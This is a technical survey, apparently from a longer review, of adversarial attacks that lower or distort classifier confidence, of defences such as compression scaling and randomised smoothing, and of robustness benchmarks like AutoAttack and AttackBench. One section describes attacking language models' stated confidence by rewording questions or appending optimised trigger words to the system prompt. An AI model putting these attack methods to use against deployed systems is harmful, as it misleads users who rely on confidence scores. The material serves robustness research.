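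$$d = -\delta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}, \qquad \delta = \min\left(\eta\,\lVert x_0\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert,\; p - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

If p changed linearly with the pixels, this step would lower it by exactly δ. The first limit on δ limits the step's length to a fraction η of the image's ℓ2 norm (1% in the experiments). The second sets the target confidence to 1/K, the lowest possible value.

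Dividing by the gradient's length also keeps the attack moving where the network is very confident and the softmax is almost flat. For one objective based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original images, compared with 1/2 at the nearest adversarial ones. An attack that moved in proportion to such a small gradient would hardly leave the starting point, whereas NewtonFool takes a step of the full permitted length.

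Jang and colleagues tested it on 5,000 MNIST digits and 1,200 traffic signs from GTSRB, a German collection with 43 classes. The average probability of the originally predicted class fell from 0.926 to 0.400 on the digits and from 0.896 to 0.245 on the signs. They call this a reduction in confidence, but the label changed on every image, so the figures after the attack are for a class the network no longer predicts. For the digits, the average confidence in the new labels must be between 0.400 and 0.600, since each new label is more probable than the old one and can have at most the remaining probability.

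The averages also stay well above the 1/K targets of 0.1 and 0.023. This is likely because the label flips long before p gets that low, and Jang and colleagues' argument for fast convergence concerns the point where it first flips. NewtonFool is designed to lower the right quantity for a study of confidence, but it has no rule that keeps the label unchanged.

### ACE, step by step

Galil and El-Yaniv added such a rule in their Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). In the black-box version, the attacker handles each image as follows:

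1. Query the target network for its label.
2. On the attacker's own proxy networks, compute the gradient of the softmax probability of that label and keep only the signs.
3. If the label is correct, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the probability. If the label is wrong, move every value by ε in the direction that raises it.
4. Query the target again and keep the altered image if the label is the same. Otherwise halve ε and repeat step 3 with the same signs. After 15 failed attempts, return the original image.

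This is the fast gradient sign method with a label check and a shrinking step. The check keeps accuracy unchanged, so an operator who monitors only accuracy will not notice the attack. Step 3 requires the true label, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge is a weakness for large-scale attacks, though they suggest that another accurate model could supply the label. An attacker might also not care whether the predictions are correct. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender might raise its model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

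They tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs. The table gives their black-box results at ε = 0.005, with the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) multiplied by 1,000. The last column gives the AURC each network would have if it ranked its predictions at random, which equals its error rate.

| Target network | Accuracy before and after | AURC before | AURC after | AURC of a random ranking |
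|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 436.9 | 240 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 185.1 | 223 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 236.9 | 282 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 209.8 | 229 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 207.8 | 265 |

Only ResNet50 ends up ranking its predictions worse than chance, so its confidence is actively misleading. The other four still rank theirs somewhat better than chance. But the proxy consisted of ten other ResNet50 networks, so the attacker in the first row could use networks of the same design as the target. A separate test on an ensemble of five ResNet50s suggests how much this matters. Proxies of other designs raised the ensemble's AURC from 63.8 to 182.1, while ResNet50 proxies raised it to 279.1. For an attacker who doesn't know the target's design, EfficientNetB0's figure is a better guide than ResNet50's.

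At a tenth of this budget, ε = 0.0005, ResNet50's AURC still doubled to 141.9, while EfficientNetB0's rose only to 78.8. That budget allows a change of 0.13 grey levels, which rounding would erase if the attacker saved the image as an ordinary file, so the attacker would have to feed the network unrounded numbers. Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, round to whole levels before they count an attack as successful, and adjust the image if rounding has made the attack fail.

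ACE also leaves part of its budget unused. At ε = 0.05, it changed ResNet50's images by an average of only 0.021, and the negative log-likelihood was slightly lower than at ε = 0.005 (2.494 against 2.615), although a larger budget should never do less damage. Similarly, the risk–coverage curves show that VGG16 made more errors at coverages above 0.6 under the smaller budget. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that such large steps overshoot, and suggest taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time. Their results are therefore best read as a lower limit on the possible damage. With direct access to EfficientNetB0, they did far more damage at ε = 0.005, and nearly all of the model's 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

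An attacker can sometimes do more damage by targeting a score other than the one the system uses. SelectiveNet is a network with a separate output that decides whether to answer. On CIFAR-10, one version answered 77.8% of the images and got 0.67% of those wrong. A white-box attack on the deciding output raised this error to 7.72%, but an attack on the ordinary softmax raised it to 8.29%. An evaluator who attacks only the reported score may therefore underestimate how far an attack can move it.

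### The underconfidence attack

ACE reverses a ranking, and its published tables contain no average fall in confidence. Obadinma and colleagues provide one. Their underconfidence attack lowers the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong, so the attacker doesn't need the true labels. If k is the label the network gave the original image, the attack minimises

$$M = p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j$$

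which is the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up, in probabilities instead of logits.

The black-box version adapts Square Attack. Obadinma and colleagues remove the initial stripes because they tend to flip the label. The attack then tries random squares, keeping each one only if it lowers M and leaves the label as k. It stops when M drops below 0.01 or after 1,000 iterations.

The search stops when the two largest probabilities, p₁ and p₂, differ by less than 0.01. Since p₁ + p₂ is at most 1, this means 2p₁ < 1.01, so the final confidence is below 0.505. With 100 classes the confidence could in principle fall to 0.01, but the search ends as soon as the top two classes are almost tied, even if both are near 0.50.

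M also differs from confidence. A square that changes the probabilities from 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 reduces M from 0.15 to 0.10, so the attack keeps it even though the confidence has risen. To reach the lowest confidence at a given budget, an attack should minimise p_k itself, keep the label check and let the search run to the end.

Obadinma and colleagues attacked 500 test images from each of three collections, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, about 13 grey levels. One of these collections, Caltech-101, contains photographs of objects in 101 classes. They averaged the results over three trained copies of each network.

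| Images | Network | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | Mean number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 0.916 | 0.465 | 74 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 0.882 | 0.404 | 119 |
| Caltech-101 | ResNet | 0.936 | 0.605 | 334 |
| Caltech-101 | Vision transformer | 0.825 | 0.536 | 326 |
| GTSRB | ResNet | 0.980 | 0.591 | 198 |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 0.922 | 0.498 | 170 |

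Few attackers would find 74 queries a burden, and the labels never change. But the "after" column is hard to use for comparing networks because the stopping rule affects the averages. On CIFAR-100, both averages are below the stopping threshold of 0.505, as expected if most images reached it. The ResNet's average on traffic signs is 0.591, so some images must have stayed above the threshold. If s is the share that did, the average is at most 0.505(1 − s) + s, so s is at least 17%. The share of images that stay above the threshold is arguably a better sign of resistance than the average.

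The stopping rule also affects how the damage varies with the budget. When Obadinma and colleagues raised ε from 0.005 to 0.25 on CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack did little more damage because, they explain, it had almost reached its peak at low budgets. That peak is specific to this attack and its stopping rule, and an attack that continued past the two-way tie might have kept doing more damage as the budget grew.

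### Lowering against raising

Obadinma and colleagues selected images with a confidence within one point of 90% and counted the queries needed to lower or raise that confidence by ten points. On CIFAR-100, lowering the ResNet's confidence took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. For the vision transformer, lowering took 20 and raising took 884. For images near 80% confidence, lowering took 6.5 queries and raising took 9.8 for the ResNet, compared with 8.8 and 55.8 for the transformer.

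Some of this asymmetry comes from the probability scale. Lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 changes the log-odds by 0.81, while raising it to 0.99 changes them by 2.40, and reaching exactly 1 would take an infinite change. The two directions are more alike from 0.80, where lowering confidence to 0.70 changes the log-odds by 0.54 and raising it to 0.90 changes them by 0.81. The ratio between those changes is 1.5, the same as the ResNet's ratio of queries. The scale doesn't explain the transformer's ratio of more than six, so lowering confidence may really be easier for some networks. Equal steps in log-odds would be a fairer test.

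### White-box and transfer results

The white-box version, based on projected gradient descent, was weaker in four of the six cases. It lowered the ResNet's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 only to 0.747, compared with 0.465 for the black-box version. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so the gap must come from how the method works. Obadinma and colleagues attribute it to the label constraint, because the gradient steps that change confidence most also tend to flip the label. To avoid flipping it, they randomly dropped most of each update (a dropout value of 0.95). They also ran only ten steps. Testing with this version alone would make the network's confidence seem much more stable than it is.

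Transfer was also weaker than a direct black-box attack. Perturbations computed on the vision transformer lowered the ResNet's mean confidence from 0.916 to 0.780 with the Square Attack version and to 0.729 with projected gradient descent. The second figure is slightly lower than the white-box attack achieved on the ResNet itself. This is possible because the attack checks only the transformer's label, so the ResNet's label can change.

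One of their results shows that labels can change when perturbations are transferred to another model. They averaged the outputs of the two networks and attacked this ensemble with perturbations made for the transformer. With the gradient version, mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. Accuracy and mean confidence cannot differ by more than the ECE, so accuracy must have fallen from at least 89% to at most 69%, which means the attack changed some labels. A transfer study needs to check labels on the target model too, or report accuracy alongside confidence.

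### Maximum miscalibration

The combined version of the attack, which Obadinma and colleagues call the maximum miscalibration attack, lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, so it again requires the true labels. A perfect version would raise the ECE to its upper bound of 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, which is 88.1% accurate, that bound is 0.991, but the attack reached only 0.606.

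The stopping rule is a likelier explanation for the shortfall than the limited number of iterations, the cause Obadinma and colleagues give. In their own test, the ECE began to level off at around 500 iterations and rose little from there to 5,000. If every correct prediction ends in a two-way tie at a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one ends at 1, the ECE is 1 − q/2, or 0.56. The actual result, 0.606, is slightly higher, presumably because some ties involve more than two classes.

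This attack and the simple underconfidence attack rank differently on different measures:

| Attack on the CIFAR-100 ResNet | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 |

The underconfidence attack lowers mean confidence more than the maximum miscalibration attack, but raises ECE less. ECE is the sum of a part from underconfident bins and a part from overconfident bins, and the first part minus the second equals accuracy minus mean confidence. The two parts are about 0.48 and 0.06 for the underconfidence attack, and 0.49 and 0.11 for maximum miscalibration. So nearly all of the extra ECE under maximum miscalibration comes from wrong predictions that the attack made more confident, which also raise the mean confidence. An evaluator interested in how far confidence falls should use the underconfidence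 attack and leave wrong predictions out of the average.

### Detection and defences

Detectors built for ordinary attacks detected underconfidence attacks less reliably. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on the ResNet and scored each by the area under its detection curve, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. On CIFAR-100, the three scored 90.1, 99.8 and 100 against Square Attack, but 54.2, 90.2 and 70.5 against its underconfidence version. The drop was much smaller for white-box attacks on traffic signs, where all three stayed above 88.

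They then ran the maximum miscalibration attack against a range of defences. These are some of the results for the ResNet on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
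| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling improves calibration on clean images but not on attacked ones. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, helps somewhat but lowers accuracy by nine points. Three networks from a public leaderboard of robust models reached an ECE of 0.209 to 0.248 after the attack. They were already poorly calibrated before it, with an ECE of 0.137 to 0.190, and their accuracy was at most 69%.

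The two defences with the lowest ECE are less impressive than they look. Adversarial Attack Against Attackers slightly alters the output logits so that an attacker's query-based search goes in the wrong direction. This doesn't make the underlying network more robust, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would handle a perturbation computed elsewhere.

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed themselves, squeezes the whole range of confidences into the top three or four of 15 bins, so every prediction has a confidence of at least 0.73. For a classifier that is right 88% of the time, this guarantees a fairly low ECE whatever the attacker does, just as reporting 0.88 for every image would. But a system with a confidence threshold of 0.7 would accept every prediction, including the wrong ones. Obadinma and colleagues reply that users can still discard the least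 confident few per cent, because the defence preserves much of the order. The maximum miscalibration attack, however, is designed to reverse that order. They report no risk–coverage curve for the defence, which would have shown how well discarding the least confident predictions works.

### Certified bounds

An attack can show only that confidence falls at least so far. A certified bound works from the other side and guarantees that no perturbation of a given size can push the confidence below some value. Obadinma and colleagues tried a method of this kind, published by Kumar and colleagues in 2020, which relies on randomised smoothing. The evaluator adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's scores. A small perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the average can't change much. In its simplest form, for noise with standard deviation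 σ, a smoothed score s and a perturbation of ℓ2 norm r, the score stays above

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(s) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, a smoothed score of 0.90 is sure to stay above 0.61.

Obadinma and colleagues tested this with 100 CIFAR-100 images, σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies. They computed the bound from the original images and again from attacked ones. The average bound was somewhat lower under the underconfidence attack, but the error bars were so wide that the researchers don't consider the difference meaningful. However, certified accuracy fell from 74% on the original images to 59% under the attack.

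These stable bounds don't mean that the smoothed network is safe from the attack. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 19.4, nearly 80 times the radius in the example above. At that distance the formula guarantees practically nothing. The noise is also five times as large as the attack's limit for any one value, which may be why it masked much of the perturbation. The guarantee also applies only to the averaged score, not to the original network's confidence. Emde and colleagues extended the approach in 2023 from the confidence of single images to worst-case bounds on the calibration error.

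### Confidence stated in words

Language models can state a confidence in their answer, such as "B, 80%". Users of a closed model often have no other measure of its confidence, because they cannot see its internal probabilities. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, adapted attacks to lower the stated number. The attacker rewords the question to minimise the stated confidence, while keeping a minimum similarity to the original wording. Unlike the image attacks, this one doesn't require the answer to stay the same.

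One version removes each word in turn to measure how much the stated confidence changes, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms. Another swaps, deletes or replaces words at random and repeats this until the confidence falls. A third leaves the question unchanged and appends a string of trigger words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every question. It finds the string with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from random combinations of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty and repeatedly recombines those that lower the average confidence most. The same string works on any number of questions.

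The main tests used two language models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer ones have long since replaced, so the figures are history and not a guide to current systems. The questions came from general, medical and legal test sets. These are the averages over all combinations of model, question set and prompting method for two of the attacks on the question:

| Result | Targeted synonyms | Random word changes |
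|---|---|---|
| Average fall in stated confidence, all questions | 5.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Share of questions on which confidence fell | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| Average fall on those questions | 18.5 points | 17.6 points |
| Originally correct answers that changed | 22.2% | 42.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in confidence of up to 30%, is the extreme case. Confidence did not fall on a typical question, but it fell considerably on a minority. Some answers also changed, which makes the numbers harder to interpret because some of the lower confidences belong to a different answer. Obadinma and Zhu could have separated the two effects by also reporting how far confidence fell on questions whose answer stayed the same.

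An attack can lower the predicted label's softmax score only so far before another class overtakes it and the label changes. A stated confidence isn't tied to the answer in this way. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 43.2% before any attack, whereas the predicted label's score in a two-class softmax is always at least 50%. An attack can therefore lower the stated confidence without bringing the model any closer to changing its answer, and no decision boundary limits how far the number can fall.

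The effect of an attack also depends on how the confidence is obtained. Obadinma and Zhu either took one answer after step-by-step reasoning, or randomly sampled several such answers and averaged their confidences. With GPT-3.5-turbo on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions, the targeted synonym attack lowered the confidence on 6.5% of questions with a single answer and 41.5% with averaging, but the falls were smaller with averaging (a mean of 5.8 points, against 8.5). With averaging, a confidence that would otherwise rarely change probably changes a little almost every time. Some of the small falls may be chance, because an attacker who tries several wordings and keeps the lowest result will sometimes find a lower average even if the wording has no effect.

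## Attack strength and the standard robustness benchmarks

The CIFAR-100 network in the previous section kept a mean confidence of 0.747 under one attack and 0.465 under another with the same perturbation budget. Such figures depend on the attack as well as the network, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

### What a small fall can mean

Let p(x) be the true-class probability for image x. The worst fall that any perturbation within the budget ε can cause is

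$$D^*(x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \bigl[\,p(x) - p(x+\delta)\,\bigr]$$

An attack finds one particular δ, so the fall in confidence it causes is a lower bound on D*, the largest possible fall. A large fall shows that the network is fragile on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the altered image through the network. If the fall is small, either the network is robust or the attack missed a better perturbation. Measured robust accuracy is likewise an upper bound on the true figure, because it counts the network as robust on every image where the attack fails.

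Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this asymmetry in *Adversarial Frontiers* to save computing time. They attack a new defence with 4,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network, and compare it with an established defence that they attacked with 12,000. If the new defence does worse at every budget, they reject it, since more queries could only lower its score. A better attack might also lower the older defence's score, so the rejection holds only relative to that defence's 12,000-query score. The shorter attack is not enough to accept a defence, because more queries might still lower its score.

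### Gradient masking, step by step

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace one form of gradient masking to the softmax. A standard attack climbs the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits. If y is the correct class, the weights are

$$w_y = p_y - 1, \qquad w_i = p_i \ \text{ for every rival class } i$$

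The negative weight lowers the correct logit, and the positive weights raise the others. Multiplying every logit by a large constant changes no predicted labels, but it moves p_y towards 1 and the other probabilities towards 0, so every weight shrinks towards 0.

The attack fails when rounding makes every entry of the gradient exactly zero. Shrinking the entries would do little harm by itself, because the attack's step uses only their signs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computer rounds p_y to exactly 1 once the correct logit leads by about 17, which makes that logit's weight in the gradient zero. At a lead of about 100, it also rounds the other classes' probabilities to 0, so the whole gradient is zero. Because zero has no sign, the attack leaves the pixels unchanged and finds no adversarial image, even though the decision boundary has not moved.

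Croce and Hein found gradient masking in a CIFAR-10 defence that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, so 100 steps of projected gradient descent had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Defences can also mask gradients with a processing step that has no useful derivative, or with random noise that changes the gradient's direction each time it is computed.

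### Extreme confidence in text classifiers

Masking can also defeat attacks that never compute a gradient. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed only the temperature of a network that sorts film reviews into two classes, then ran four standard text attacks on it. Three of the attacks swap words, and the fourth, DeepWordBug, alters characters. Such attacks try edits and look for ones that lower the probability of the predicted class. If that probability is 0.9999 before and after nearly every edit, the search has very little information to guide it.

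| Classifier | Mean confidence, no attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under PWWS | Accuracy under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Very low temperature | 99.98% | 89.0% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| The same, attacker recalibrates | | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Trained with DDi | 99.97% | 87.9% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
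| The same, attacker recalibrates | | 87.9% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

The second classifier gives every text the same label as the first, yet it appears about three times as robust. To recalibrate, the attacker fits a temperature on clean labelled texts, attacks the rescaled copy, and feeds the resulting texts to the original classifier. Any text that fools the copy also fools the original, because the two always give the same label.

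The temperature change in the DDi rows was unintentional. DDi is a form of adversarial training that normalises its gradients, and Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to this normalisation. When they added it to two other adversarial training methods, the resulting classifiers also became overconfident and seemed far more robust until they were recalibrated.

A very high temperature, which holds confidence near 50%, had a smaller masking effect, raising accuracy under DeepWordBug to 32.2%. Ordinary calibration didn't undo this effect, so the attacker had to search for the temperature at which the attack worked best, which brought accuracy down to 22.0%. Raina and colleagues recommend calibration as a minimum in every robustness evaluation, and the slower search when computing time allows. Calibration doesn't remove real gains in robustness. A classifier that they trained at a temperature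 of 200 reached 35.2% accuracy under DeepWordBug after calibration, compared with 21.1% for the same training at a normal temperature.

The paper also reports average confidences, which is rare in this literature. On the texts that PWWS produced, the original classifier's mean confidence was 86.0%, eleven points lower than without an attack. The low-temperature version's mean confidence was 99.95%, a drop of 0.03 points. Some of the difference arises because lowering the softmax temperature raises confidence directly, and some because the attack finds less effective edits. An evaluator can separate the two effects by finding the perturbations at a calibrated temperature and then measuring confidence on them at both temperatures.

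### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and several colleagues collected common mistakes in robustness evaluations into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The checklist gives advice and does not produce a score, for confidence or anything else. They warn that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, and that following them blindly will probably do harm, because each item has to fit the defence being tested. They also meant the checklist to change over time, and the version of 18 February 2019 lists the most common flaws as of that date.

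The paper also notes that careful re-testing is laborious. Researchers who examined a group of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. A year after the checklist appeared, Croce and Hein reported that even researchers who tried to follow it could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each defence, and set out to build a test that needed no tuning.

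### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them changes its predicted label. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step size. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and, in a run of 100 steps, checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

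One version of Auto-PGD climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other climbs a loss that Croce and Hein designed to resist rescaling, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat with logits 4, 2 and 0, the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 5 gives −10/20, which is also −0.5, so no choice of temperature can flatten this loss. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

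The choice of loss affected attack strength more than the step rule did. Over 43 models, the strongest fixed-step setting left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with the DLR loss. Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, lowered these to 54.0% and 48.5%.

These are Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 defences, at ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

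| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2018 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon, 2019 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang, 2020 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Chan, 2020 | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
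| Xiao, 2020 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The first row is plain adversarial training, and the three white-box attacks agree to within half a point. On Pang's defence, Auto-PGD took four points off the accuracy with one loss and all of it with the other. On Xiao's, FAB changed no labels at all, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best. An evaluator who relied on any single attack would have overrated at least one of these defences by nearly 14 points. (Atzmon and colleagues had evidently used something better than cross-entropy themselves, since their own figure was only three points too high.)

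Croce and Hein re-tested over 50 models from 35 papers. For all but one of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure. The gap exceeded ten points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. The remaining tests involved networks with random components, for which they averaged 20 gradients at each step. The gap exceeded ten points in seven of these nine cases.

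AutoAttack reports only robust accuracy. A wrong prediction means that the correct class has a probability of at most 0.5, so a robust accuracy of 60% means that the true-class probability can fall to 0.5 or below on at least 40% of the images. Robust accuracy doesn't measure how far confidence fell on the other 60%, where an image whose confidence dropped from 0.99 to 0.51 counts the same as one whose confidence didn't change.

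Averaging the confidence over AutoAttack's perturbed images wouldn't show how far an attack can lower it, because FAB stops at or near the decision boundary and the DLR loss can improve while confidence rises. If the logits go from 3, 2 and 0 to 3, 2 and −2, the DLR loss rises from −0.33 to −0.20, which is an improvement for the attack, but the confidence also rises, from 0.71 to 0.73. An evaluator who cares about confidence would do better to use an ensemble of attacks that lower confidence directly.

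### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. The usual budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. The leaderboard had more than 120 entries by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Each entry lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated, neither of which measures confidence. The second figure allows an entry to be corrected when a stronger attack is found, without changing the standard test.

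Accuracy under the same test has improved somewhat since 2020. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best defence in Croce and Hein's tables kept 59.5% accuracy, while the best two of the 20 that Scionis and colleagues took from RobustBench and other sources for their 2026 study each kept 67.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the one ℓ∞ model from 2020 kept 27.6%, and the best of ten in 2026 kept 53.9%. All these figures except the 2020 CIFAR-10 one come from only 1,000 images each, so a difference of a point or two would mean little, but these gaps are larger.

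### AttackBench and the best known result

AutoAttack does not show how much its attacks have missed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which tests the attacks themselves. It runs each attack on the same networks with the same number of queries and records the smallest perturbation the attack finds that changes each image's label. The smallest value from any attack is the best known result for that image.

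Each attack then has a curve of robust accuracy against ε, and a stronger attack has a smaller area under it. The optimality score compares that area with the area for the best known results:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{best}}}$$

A_none is the area for an attack that never succeeds, and all areas are measured up to the ε where the best known results bring accuracy to zero. Suppose attack A needs 2, 4 and 6 grey levels to flip three images, and attack B needs 5, 3 and 9. The best known results are 2, 3 and 6, so the range ends at 6. Each area is the average distance, with distances above 6 counted as 6. The areas are 4 for attack A, 4.67 for attack B, 3.67 for the best known results and 6 for A_none. Attack A scores 86% and attack B scores 57%. B is the weaker attack, but it is worth running both because only B finds the best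 known perturbation for the second image.

Cinà and colleagues report on 102 attacks, nine networks and two datasets. Their most worrying result is that Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. If a paper names its attack but not its implementation, readers therefore know little about how strong the attack was. They also found that many libraries return the perturbation from the last step, even if an earlier step found a better one.

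AttackBench scores each attack relative to the others in its pool. If they all do badly against a defence that masks gradients, the least bad one can still score close to 100%. The benchmark also measures only label changes. An equivalent for confidence would take the lowest true-class probability that any attack reached for each image at each perturbation budget ε, and plot the average over images against ε. Neither AttackBench nor RobustBench publishes such a curve.

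### One budget or the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues build on AttackBench to choose combinations of attacks. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly give more queries to whichever attack raises the average optimality most per query. They designed the combinations on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. At 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 for ℓ1, on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞.

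The results were closer at AutoAttack's standard budgets. For ℓ2, the combinations lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and by as much as 4.8 points more on one ImageNet model. For ℓ∞, the norm used to train most of these defences, AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more than the combinations. This is decent evidence that AutoAttack misses few adversarial examples on adversarially trained networks at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, though both AutoAttack and the combinations rely mainly on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains no black-box attacks and would give misleading results for defences that hide their gradients.

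They also criticise reading the curve at a single point. Over the range of budgets they tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two in the ℓ∞ ranking. Some of these changes are harmless, because at tiny budgets the order mostly follows accuracy on unperturbed images. For ℓ∞, they found only one pair of defences that swapped places beyond the standard budget. The choice of norm mattered more. The CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first for ℓ∞ was in the bottom half for each of the other three norms.

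Durgule's study includes a starker example, with small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One network was trained against attacks with ε = 0.1 and another against attacks with ε = 0.2. At a test budget of 0.1, their accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, but at 0.2 the first kept only 8.4% and the second 68.2%. A benchmark that used only the smaller budget would have shown them as nearly equal.

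Durgule also recorded the loss at every step of the attack at ε = 0.1. The two networks ended with similar mean losses, 0.388 and 0.440, which correspond to typical true-class probabilities of 0.68 and 0.64. Similar losses are expected here, since the networks' accuracies at ε = 0.1 differ by 2.3 points. Durgule concludes that the loss doesn't reliably indicate robustness, which would matter for anyone who measures confidence, but he compared these losses with the 60-point accuracy gap at ε = 0.2.

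His result on gradient direction is more convincing. At the first step, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in one network and 0.20 in the other, although the two networks had almost the same accuracy at that budget. Smooth, steady gradients are therefore poor evidence of robustness.

### Fixed suites and adaptive attacks

An attacker designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works. Recalibrating an overconfident classifier before attacking it is a simple example. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker averages gradients over many draws of the noise. If the defence cleans the image before classifying it, the attacker also computes the gradient through the cleaning step.

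A fixed suite such as AutoAttack has practical advantages over adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. Every defence faces the same test, so results are comparable between papers and developers can't choose a weak attack for their own defence. Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and one may fail because of the attacker's mistakes even when the defence is weak. Croce and Hein obtained all their corrections to the reported robustness of deterministic models without adapting their attacks to each defence.

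On the other side, a suite that never changes can't anticipate a new kind of defence. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviews several examples. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, looked robust until researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. A later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. (The review is second-hand and not always exact. It describes AutoAttack's corrections as above ten points "in most cases", but the original count is 13 of 49.)

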